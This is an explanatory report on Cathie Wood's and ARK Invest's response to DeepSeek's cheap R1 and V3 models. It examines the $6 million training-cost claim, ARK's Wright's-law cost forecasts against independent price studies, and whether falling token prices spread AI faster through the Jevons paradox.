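# Cathie Wood's reaction to DeepSeek and cheaper frontier AI models

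## What happened in January 2025, and what did Cathie Wood say about it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company founded by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on many tests. On 27 January, investors sold shares across the AI industry, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day. Cathie Wood, who runs the American investment firm ARK Invest, welcomed the news. She told Bloomberg TV that AI costs "were collapsing anyway" and that lower costs were good for the world.

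### DeepSeek's two models

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them, and a developer pays for it before anyone uses the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it costs money with every use. Developers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word. Both training and inference run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and Nvidia is the main supplier.

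DeepSeek launched its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later, according to UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns*. V3 is a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which keeps computing costs down. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more tokens per answer. DeepSeek created R1 by training the base version of V3 on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It rewarded correct answers and left the model largely free in how it reached them.

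*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the company's R1 model with OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on a set of doctoral-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%, and on one of the coding tests, 53.3% to 61.7%.

Wood and many others call R1 "open source", though "open-weight" is more exact. DeepSeek published the parameters under a license that lets anyone use and build on them, but it did not release the training data, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) does not count R1 as truly open source.

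### The $6 million figure

Investors were alarmed by the cost of training, which most press reports put at "under $6 million". The figure comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying its GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The GPUs were H800s, Nvidia chips with reduced bandwidth that American export rules still allowed into China when DeepSeek bought them. The table adds the figures that DeepSeek later gave for turning V3 into R1.

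| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pre-training) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3 in total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1: additional training on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

On the day of the selloff, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, checked whether the V3 figure was believable. By his numbers, each token needs about 333 billion calculations, and DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs could do nearly 4 billion billion calculations a second. At full speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 0.7 million GPU hours. DeepSeek reported almost four times that, which leaves ample room for the fact that chips never run at full speed. Thompson concluded that the burden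 of proof lay with the doubters.

DeepSeek stated plainly that its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and test runs. Because the figure is based on a rental price, it also leaves out the cost of owning a cluster. It doesn't include salaries or the GPUs that serve the model to users either. Thompson pointed out that nobody could build the company for that amount.

Much of the press left out these limits. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put the $6 million at 3% to 5% of o1's reported development cost. This compares the cost of V3's final training run with the cost of developing a different kind of model.

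### The selloff of 27 January

Nvidia's share price depended on the expectation that a few very large buyers would keep up their capital expenditure, or capex, on chips and data centers. The biggest of these buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run enormous cloud data centers. Meta planned to spend $65 billion in 2025 and Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion, according to press reports that the think tank Bruegel (2025) collected. If a Chinese company could train a comparable model for a few million dollars on weaker chips, perhaps these buyers had ordered too much.

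On Monday 27 January investors acted on that thought. Nvidia fell 17%, in what Reuters called a record loss of market value, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell more than 3%. McKenna reported that afternoon that Broadcom, which also designs chips, was down over 19%, and TSMC, which manufactures them for Nvidia and others, was down more than 15%. Power companies that had risen on hopes of selling electricity to data centers fell even further, Constellation Energy by 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter.

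The timing of the panic is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and R1 had been out for a week. In the meantime, DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. Thompson attributed the panic to several shocks at once: a Chinese company had caught up, its costs were low, and it had done so despite American limits on chip exports. American developers had found it easiest to keep buying better hardware from Nvidia, but DeepSeek had shown that hard work on software could also produce better models.

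Nvidia and the technology analyst Gene Munster both responded to the sell-off the same day. Nvidia argued in a statement that inference still needs large numbers of its GPUs. Axios' *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path* quotes the statement but wrongly describes inference as training. Munster made a similar case in a post on X, arguing that the big customers want the fastest route to human-level AI, not a cheaper one.

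### Wood and ARK

Wood founded ARK about a decade before these events to invest in what the firm calls "disruptive innovation". Its best-known fund, the ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK), held $6.5 billion in January 2025. Catelli (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Cathie Wood welcomes AI competition as DeepSeek could lower costs*, that the fund gained 8% in 2024, little more than a third of the S&P 500's rise, but was up nearly 10% for the new year by late January.

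ARK's holdings gave Wood a financial interest in cheaper AI. At the end of 2024, Tesla made up 15.9% of ARKK and the software company Palantir 5.8%, according to ARK Invest's *Factsheet ARKK*. Across its funds, ARK also held about $272 million of Meta and $196 million of Amazon, according to HoldingsIntel's *Cathie Wood Portfolio*. All four companies buy computing power on a large scale or sell products that depend on it, so cheap AI should help them. ARK still owned some Nvidia and TSMC, but Nvidia was not among ARKK's ten largest positions. ARK therefore stood to gain if value moved from chips to the companies that use them. But the market did not reward all of those companies on 27 January, when Palantir was down 7% by mid-afternoon.

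### What Wood said, January to March 2025

ARK Invest first commented in issue 448 of its weekly newsletter, *DeepSeek Has Introduced Advanced Reasoning To The Open-Source Community, & More*, from about 27 January. Its analysts treated R1 as a technical achievement. They noted that R1 rivaled o1 two months after o1's full release, and that DeepSeek could use it to teach smaller models to reason. They also wondered whether the Chinese government had helped. They did not mention falling costs, which soon became ARK's main theme.

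Wood introduced that theme in the Bloomberg TV interview. The news site Investing.com reported on it on 28 January, and *Fortune* published Catelli's fuller report the next day. After saying that costs were collapsing anyway, Wood added that DeepSeek "has stepped it up a notch". She said hyperscalers such as Meta and Amazon would benefit because they would pay less and could borrow DeepSeek's techniques. She also argued against heavy regulation of AI and said that ARK was looking more closely at China.

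Wood was more specific in a post on X from the same days, quoted in Pooley (2025), *AI Just Got 90 to 99.99 Percent Cheaper*. She wrote that DeepSeek "may be accelerating the pace of change" in costs that were already falling dramatically, and that faster declines would add to demand. She wrote that most of the new demand would be for inference, which she called a more competitive market for GPUs than training. This means that total demand for chips can grow while Nvidia's dominance weakens.

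ARK Invest expanded on the remark in newsletter 449, *Video-Centric Social Media Encourages Impulse Purchases, & More* (2025), from about 3 February. The firm wrote that R1 seemed to continue a trend of several years in which training costs fell by roughly 75% a year. It also wrote that cheaper models were "spurring demand for the platforms and infrastructure supporting them", so at this point it expected data center builders to benefit too.

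The newsletter also cited Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who had estimated the capex behind R1 at about $1.3 billion. ARK described this as "more than an order of magnitude" above $6 million, and it is in fact more than two hundred times as much. Both figures could be right, because the $1.3 billion is the price of machines that DeepSeek can use for years, while the $6 million is the cost of renting machines for a single job.

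By 17 February, Wood sounded less sure of the facts but firmer about the trend. In *ARK's Cathie Wood on Musk, Trump, DeepSeek, and Bitcoin*, Baselli (2025) asked her for Morningstar what the lesson had been. She replied, in part, "$6 million, really?" She did not know how much pre-training had come before, and she left open whether model building was moving out of the cloud to "high end workstations". "We don't have all the answers," she said. But she said DeepSeek was "just following that pattern" on costs, at much the same pace as OpenAI and Anthropic.

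In January, Wood described DeepSeek as stepping things up a notch, but three weeks later she described it as merely keeping up. It is hard to see how she could place DeepSeek on a cost curve while doubting the only cost it had published. She also said in the interview that ARK had been shifting its portfolios from hardware such as Nvidia's toward software such as Palantir's and what she calls "embodied AI", such as Tesla's.

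Wood's last statement of the period came in an onstage interview on 4 March, which Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast released a week later as *Cathie Wood on What Comes Next in AI and Big Tech* (2025). The hosts asked whether businesses and hyperscalers had changed their spending on AI. Wood said she had seen no change at all, and cited a conversation with a large AI provider that she could not name. She praised open models for speeding up the development of closed ones. She also expected subscription software, such as Salesforce's, to lose out.

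Wood's account of DeepSeek itself was less reliable. She said ARK's analysts had pored over the R1 paper, which she thought had come out in December. The V3 paper came out in December, and the R1 paper followed in January. The error is small, but the cost figure was in the V3 paper, so anyone who confuses the two papers will attribute V3's cost to R1, as much of the press did.

She also brought up the workstation again. According to its papers, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs and R1 on 512, far more than a workstation holds. The idea may have come from the small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. A good desktop machine can run these models, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek trained them on one.

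By March Wood had an explanation for the low price: DeepSeek had done a lot of pre-training beforehand, apparently with the help of a cluster of 50,000 GPUs. But the $5.576 million already includes pre-training, which makes up about 96% of it. (The $294,000 for R1's own training does exclude pre-training, but DeepSeek had not yet published that number.) Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had made the claim about 50,000 GPUs in January. Thompson guessed that it went back to a post by Patel about how many Nvidia chips of that generation DeepSeek had. Even if DeepSeek did own 50,000 GPUs, it could have trained the model on 2,048 of them.

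Wood was right, though, that DeepSeek had spent far more than $6 million to get where it was. Her mistakes don't settle whether her larger argument is correct. She argued that DeepSeek continued a fall in AI costs that was already under way, that cheaper AI will spread faster and that this is good, and that as it spreads, value will move up the technology stack, from chips and data centers to platforms and finished applications.

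## Did DeepSeek confirm ARK's forecast of falling AI costs?

DeepSeek's training cost roughly fitted the trend ARK had already described, and two well-informed observers said so within days. The trend in inference costs is harder to judge. ARK's estimates range from about 7 times cheaper each year to 100 times cheaper, and independent studies disagree even more widely, mostly because they measure different things.

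### Wright's law

ARK bases its cost forecasts on Wright's law, which goes back to the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. As ARK Invest (2024) defines it, unit costs fall by a constant percentage every time the total number of units ever produced doubles. In symbols:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Under Wright's law, costs fall only as fast as production accumulates, whereas the better-known Moore's law is based on time, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years.

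On a May 2026 panel transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, Wood said that AI costs, for hardware and software combined, drop 54% with every cumulative doubling. She was answering the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who doubted that costs were coming down when AI capex was "off the charts". At that rate, a 75% fall in costs each year would take about 1.8 doublings, so cumulative production would have to grow to roughly 3.4 times its size every year. A yearly fall of 99% would take almost six doublings, or growth to about 60 times its size.

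Wood described production here as "data per unit of a computing power". Her other examples on the panel were industrial robots and sequenced human genomes, which people can count and add up. Data per unit of computing power is a ratio, so it doesn't accumulate. It is also already a measure of efficiency. If a computer handles twice as much data with the same computing power, the cost per unit of data should fall by about half, almost by definition, and 54% is close to that. Wood may have been shortening a more careful definition, but as she put it, nobody can count how many doublings took place in 2025 or test the 54%.

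ARK's yearly rates are easier to test. A fall of 75% makes something 4 times cheaper, 85% about 6.7 times, 95% 20 times and 99% 100 times, so a few percentage points make a large difference when the rate is already high.

### Was DeepSeek's training cost on trend?

If training costs fall 75% a year, a run that initially costs $100 million would cost $25 million after one year and $6.25 million after two. The two-year figure is close to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whom Pooley cites, compared $100 million for American models with $5 million for DeepSeek's.

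The similarity between this fall in cost and ARK's forecast proves little. It supports the forecast only if V3 is as good as the $100 million model, about two years separate them, and both figures cover the same expenses. DeepSeek's figure covers the GPU time for one model at a rental price. If the $100 million includes any research, salaries or failed attempts, the fall will look steeper than it was.

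Within days of the selloff, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, made a more careful comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He took the $6 million at face value and compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality falls by a factor of about 4 a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by a factor of about two in training cost. V3 would therefore be "on trend" if it cost about one eighth as much to train as those models.

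Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, the trend would put V3's cost at one eighth of that, or $3.75 million, which is somewhat less than V3 actually cost. He called DeepSeek's costs "on-trend at best" and said what was new was that a Chinese company had reached them first.

Amodei's factor of 4 is the same as ARK's 75% decline, and he knew what real training runs cost. But he also had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports. His factor of 4 is also a guess. In 2020 his team estimated a gain of 1.68 times a year from better algorithms alone, and he thought progress had sped up since.

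The essay also explains how companies' spending can rise while the cost of reaching a given level of quality falls. Companies spend the savings on training a smarter model, because they expect it to be worth more. ARK's 75% figure therefore applies to the cost of matching an older model's quality, which companies have little reason to do.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), published by SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025, reached a similar conclusion. It noted that V3's advantage was over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and that a newer model should need less computing power to match an older one. It credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach its combination of cost and quality, and expected that costs might fall another fivefold by the end of the year. It also cited estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 4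 a year, equivalent to a 75% reduction. ARK's 75% also includes cheaper hardware, so the two estimates agree less closely than the matching percentages suggest.

ARK relied on this analysis for its claim that the capex "to train R1" was about $1.3 billion. The article now puts DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. These sums cover around 50,000 GPUs that DeepSeek shares with Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. The two companies use them for trading, research and serving users as well as training. Much of the press had understated the cost of R1, but ARK overstated it by counting the cost of all the GPUs as the cost of training one model.

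The 75% figure is also in some doubt. An older ARK Invest analysis estimated that training costs were falling about tenfold a year. Its example was an image-recognition network that cost about $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $10 in 2019, and ARK expected the cost to reach $1 in 2020. Pooley gives $4.59 for training an image-recognition system in 2021, down from $1,113 in 2017. If both series describe the same task, the tenfold pace did not last, and the average decline over the four years was almost exactly 75% a year. According to ETF Trends, ARK has also estimated that training costs halve every nine months, a decline of about 60% a year.

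### ARK's changing estimate for inference

Since early 2024, ARK has kept its estimate of the annual fall in AI training costs at 75%, but it has substantially raised its estimate for inference costs. A year before R1, ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) put the fall in inference costs at about 86% a year. Two years later, the firm's research director, Frank Downing, gave 99% in ARK Invest's *AI Infrastructure*, a video lesson on the *Big Ideas 2026* report. Wood used the same number in a conversation with the Chinese fund manager Huabao, which the financial site JRJ (2026) published on 19 November.

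| Date | Source | Yearly fall in inference costs | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | ARK Invest, *Big Ideas 2024* | about 86% | about 7 |
| January 2025 | Wood on X, quoted by Pooley | 85% to 90% | 6.7 to 10 |
| February 2025 | Wood, interviewed by Baselli | 85% to 95% | 6.7 to 20 |
| Early 2026 | ARK Invest, on *Big Ideas 2026* | 99% | 100 |
| May 2026 | Wood at the Milken Institute | up to 95% | up to 20 |
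| November 2026 | Wood, in JRJ | 99% | 100 |

In the November conversation, Wood thanked DeepSeek for the change. She said ARK had originally estimated that costs would fall 85% a year, and that DeepSeek's sudden arrival had made it 99%. That is hard to reconcile with her statement in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "just following that pattern". After one year, costs would be about 15 times as high with an 85% fall as with a 99% fall. If DeepSeek caused that difference, it overturned ARK's forecast rather than confirming it.

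Wood could answer that DeepSeek was itself on trend and then sped up everyone else by publishing its methods. Her January post allowed for an acceleration. But in May 2026, well after competitors had had time to copy DeepSeek, her figure was still "up to 95 percent".

A simpler explanation is that ARK changed what it was measuring. The 86% came from the prices that OpenAI charged for successive versions of its GPT models. The 99% is the one-year fall in the cost of reaching a given score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). ARK's other measures from the same period differ. The price for software development fell 91% between April and December 2025, from $3.50 to $0.32 per million tokens, according to tmfnk's *ARK Invest Big Ideas 2026*, a summary of the report. ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays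 hitting $1.5trn by 2030* gives ARK's average decline as 95% a year for models that score above 50% on benchmarks. Even in early 2024, ARK's chart showed one series of OpenAI prices falling at 92% a year, so the firm had seen declines steeper than 85% before R1 came out.

Still, R1 was far cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, according to S&P Global. The models' full releases were about two months apart, and a 27-fold price difference over that time looks like far more than the continuation of a trend.

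However, this compares prices, which include the seller's profit or loss. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win users. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. One of DeepSeek's most important cost-saving techniques, which cuts the memory needed to keep track of a conversation by about 93%, had been public since May 2024.

### What independent studies found

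Several groups have since measured how fast prices fall when quality stays the same. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate based on the cost of completing tasks.

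Two other studies are closer to ordinary price statistics. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked token prices within market tiers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the capability of hundreds of models from their benchmark scores and calculated how list prices across the market changed for a given level of capability.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall | Times cheaper |
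|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price for a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 89% to 99.9% | 9 to 900 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | From 2023 | 92% | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% | 5 to 10 |
| Du | Token price of economy models | 2020 to 2026 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |

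ARK's range of 85% to 95% falls well within the range of the first three rows. Its 99% figure can be reached only for certain scores on certain tests. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the fastest declines it had found were recent and might not last.

Estimates of how fast costs fall can depend more on the choice of score than on the choice of study. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Estimates also depend on the statistical method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* checked its main result against a second coding benchmark and obtained halving times of 2.43, 1.41 or 1.03 months from the same data, depending on how it fitted the line. These are equivalent to annual falls of about 31-fold,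 365-fold and more than 3,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 rates. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include many more models. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per answer if it uses more tokens.

Zhu's rate is lower still because it covers all models on sale and counts each listing about equally, however few people use it. Customers can do better than this average by switching to the best bargains. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found a fall of 86% a year with all models counted equally and 95% with heavily used models counted more. This is good support for ARK's 95%, although the sample is small and the second estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

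Zhu found that prices at constant capability fell in steps as new models came out. February 2025, when R1 entered the data, accounted for a fifth of the total decline, and Zhu attributes roughly a third of that month's drop to R1. By the same rough method, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model had about twice as much effect in September. R1 therefore lowered prices noticeably, but other companies' models lowered them more. The whole decline took place in 2025, and Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026, which fits poorly with a November 2026 claim that costs are dropping 99% a year.

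All of these studies are about using models, so support for ARK's 75% figure for training still comes mainly from Amodei's guess and the estimates that SemiAnalysis cited.

### Could the decline run out?

At the Milken Institute panel, Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked whether the most optimistic descriptions of AI are based on existing technology or on extrapolating from the last three years. He said that progress had come partly from better algorithms and partly from huge increases in computing power and data. The more it owes to computing power and data, he argued, the sooner diminishing returns should set in. As an example, he said that fifteen years earlier many people had predicted self-driving cars would soon put professional drivers out of work, because they assumed that early improvements would continue at the same rate.

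Goolsbee was talking about how capable AI will become, but his objection also applies to a forecast that extrapolates from past cost declines. Gundlach and colleagues' findings partly support him. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference, and the cost of running the most advanced models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. But after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition, they still found that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. Zhu found that the average model on sale kept improving, so capability had not levelled off by mid-2026.

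Wood's reply was about self-driving transport, where she expects the winner to take most of the market and Tesla to beat Waymo on cost. She said innovation happens "slowly, slowly, and then all at once", and that it has now reached the "all at once" stage. This partly answers the example of self-driving cars, because progress still counts if it comes late, but it doesn't address Goolsbee's question about how much of the improvement came from spending more.

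Wright's law gives ARK a partial answer, but it depends on rapid growth in production. Under the law, costs fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, not each year, and each doubling takes as many new units as were made before it. At Wood's figure of 54% per doubling, costs can keep falling by 75% a year only if cumulative production more than triples every year.

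## Do cheaper models spread AI faster, and is that good?

Businesses use far more AI than they did in January 2025 and spend far more on it, even though the price of any given ability has fallen sharply. That is roughly what Wood expected. But lower prices explain only part of the growth, and by autumn 2026 use was growing barely fast enough to offset the latest price cuts. Wood has said a lot about the benefits of faster spread and very little about misuse.

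### The Jevons paradox

Wood reasons that a lower price makes AI worth using for tasks that used to be too expensive, so use grows faster than the price falls. She thinks competition from open-weight models speeds up both the price cuts and adoption. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the basic mechanism, in which each price cut makes more uses of AI worth their cost.

If use grows enough to outweigh the gain in efficiency, total consumption rises, which is called the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase total coal consumption, because people would find more uses for cheaper steam power.

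A price cut doesn't always raise total spending. After a 90% cut, each token costs a tenth of what it did, so spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. If use grows fivefold, spending halves. The same is true of chips. If better software gets ten times as many tokens out of each GPU, demand for GPUs rises only if demand for tokens grows more than tenfold.

Two executives reasoned this way on the day of the selloff, as McKenna (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox; his company was about to spend $80 billion on the assumption that demand would grow. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wrote on X that making computing dramatically cheaper expands the market for it, and that "the markets are getting it wrong". Both were responding to investors, not to Wood, whose interview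 the press had not yet reported.

### Did use grow faster than prices fell?

ARK Invest's main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of competing models. In early 2026 its research director, Frank Downing, said that token use on OpenRouter had grown more than 25-fold since December 2024, and he linked this to the Jevons paradox. ARK's figure of a 99% yearly fall in costs comes from the same talk. Together, these numbers would undermine his point. After a 99% price cut, use has to grow 100-fold to keep spending level, and 25-fold growth would cut spending by three quarters.

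But the 99% applies only to customers who were content with last year's ability, and many were not. Downing's colleague Jozef Soja noted in ARK Invest's *AI Productivity* that the price of the best models had stayed fairly stable. According to a seminar summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin found that the average price across OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud, weighted by use, stayed roughly flat while the price per unit of intelligence fell. If OpenRouter's customers paid about the same per token as before, their spending grew nearly as fast as their use, and they were responding to better models at least as much as to cheaper tokens. Some of the growth may also have come from developers who moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere.

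Price elasticity is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated it at "just above one" in the short run and saw limited scope for the Jevons paradox. If it were 1.1, for example, a 90% price cut would raise use about 12.6-fold but spending by only 26%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that demand overall responds weakly to price, but it also found signs of the paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people began using for many more tasks. Short-run estimates miss products that take a year to build, so Wood could be right over a longer period.

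Ramp (2026), which provides a platform for managing business spending, reported in the spring that its customers' average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025. With an elasticity just above one, price cuts alone could not have caused this growth, so better models and new products, especially coding agents, must account for much of it.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. Use had to grow by 69% to keep spending level, and Ramp doubted that it would grow that much. In August the heaviest-spending 1% of firms cut their spending per employee by almost 10%, although summer holidays may explain part of that. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune (2026) that the falling prices were a "crack in the AI thesis".

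Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price fell another 21% in October, yet total AI spending rose 1.65% to a new peak. If both figures cover the same purchases, use grew by about 29%, slightly more than the 27% needed to keep spending level. This fits the Jevons paradox, but only narrowly, and some of that growth would surely have happened without the price cut.

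### How widely has AI spread?

The share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI reached 56.8% in October 2026. It jumped after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and has climbed steadily since, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The steady climb is not evidence that R1 sped up adoption, though adoption might have slowed without cheaper models. The measure also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, where very cheap models might matter most. Surveys that count any reported use give much higher figures. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) cites one by McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business.

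Most firms that pay for AI buy little of it. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee, while the median among the top 1% was $10,200. Kharazian found that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and that heavy spending has not spread much beyond technology, finance and technical services. Customer service is a promising exception, with its share rising from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects such work to run on cheaper, faster models. This is the best evidence so far for Wood's claim that low prices open up new uses.

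Some companies have switched to Chinese models to save money. Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants, was paying Anthropic more than it paid its own staff of over two dozen. In June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which was "just 10x cheaper", its founder, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In *US Companies Increasingly Turn To Cheaper Chinese AI*, Zhou (2026) compared an hour of coding that cost $10 on Anthropic's Claude with the same work on DeepSeek for under 50 cents. But switching to a cheaper model is different from the Jevons paradox. Lindy's AI spending will fall unless its traffic grows at least tenfold.

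It is hard to say how common such switches are. On OpenRouter, American companies sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February to early July 2026, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). But developers use OpenRouter to try different models, so these figures may overstate how often companies switch. Among Ramp's customers, DeepSeek topped a June list of vendors winning new buyers, but only 0.1% of businesses had paid it in April, compared with 34.4% for Anthropic, according to Shen (2026) in *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI*.

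Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looked at the 5.8% of AI-buying businesses that used platforms offering open and Chinese models. Almost all of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and the median firm among them spent about 23 times as much per employee as the median AI buyer. Ramp interprets this to mean that cheap models let these firms do more with AI. The firms may also have looked for cheaper models because their AI bills were large.

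Open models may lower prices even for customers who never use them. Demirer and colleagues found open models 90% cheaper than closed models of similar intelligence. In July 2026, Ramp noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had lost little business to open models and had not made broad price cuts. That month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) portrayed it as a threat to expensive American models. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced several price cuts. The timing fits Wood's view of competition, but the two companies were also competing with each other.

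### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

Customers care about the cost of a finished job, which depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Reasoning models need more tokens per answer, and agents call a model repeatedly as they carry out multi-step jobs on their own. If the price per token falls 90% but an agent uses 20 times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much as before.

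*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that when tokens get cheaper, developers use the savings to have models check and refine their work. It also counts the expected cost of mistakes as part of a task's cost. Suppose an agent uses 10 cents of computing and has a 1% chance of making a $50 mistake. The expected cost is 60 cents, and a 90% cut in computing costs lowers it only to 51 cents. Cheaper tokens therefore help most where mistakes cost little, as in drafting text that a person will read anyway.

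ARK's AI bills have risen as unit costs have fallen. Wood told the Milken Institute panel in May 2026 that use inside the firm "started out $20 a month" and then went to $200. She said everyone was running out of tokens and ARK's chief futurist was willing to pay $2,000 a month. She offered this as proof that the tools are valuable.

### Mallaby's objection

Sebastian Mallaby had raised this issue earlier on the same panel. Wood had opened by arguing that AI is not a bubble. The internet boom of the late 1990s ended badly, she said, because the technologies weren't ready and cost too much, whereas now "the costs are low enough". Mallaby agreed about the technology, grading it A+, but he gave a C- to the business model of the companies that build the big models. Only about 5% of OpenAI's more than 900 million users paid anything, he said, and leaked documents showed that the company expected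 to burn through $660 billion by 2030.

Mallaby then raised what he called his one objection to Wood's "otherwise persuasive presentation", asking how costs could be falling when "CapEx in AI is off the charts". Wood replied with Wright's law and her figures for falling AI costs. She added that with each doubling of cumulative output, the cost of sequencing a human genome falls 40% and the cost of an industrial robot falls 50%. The moderator then turned to economic growth, and Mallaby did not return to his objection.

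Wood meant the cost of a unit of AI, while Mallaby meant the total that companies invest. Both can be right, and if the Jevons paradox holds, total spending should rise as unit costs fall. ARK expects yearly spending on data center equipment to nearly triple to $1.4 trillion by 2030 while unit costs keep falling. High capital spending is therefore not evidence against Wood's cost figures.

Her answer still didn't address Mallaby's worry about whether customers will ever pay enough to cover the investment. Falling unit costs don't settle that, and if prices fall just as fast, they make the investment harder to recover. Wood gave a better answer later in the discussion, when she said that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion in December to $30 billion in April.

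The technology analyst Benedict Evans, also on the panel, said that new users and agents increase the demand for computing while more efficient inference reduces it, and that nobody knows when efficiency will catch up. He thought demand was far ahead of supply for the time being. Wood conceded that customers would at some point pause to work out the economics of agents. By September, according to Ramp, some companies had begun steering staff away from the most expensive models.

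### Is faster spread good?

In January 2025 Wood told Bloomberg TV that American regulation had "started to intrude" on AI, which she compared to the internet in the early 1990s, Catelli reported. "Now is not the time to regulate it heavily," she said. The comparison to the early internet is already out of date, since more than half of Ramp's customers now pay for AI.

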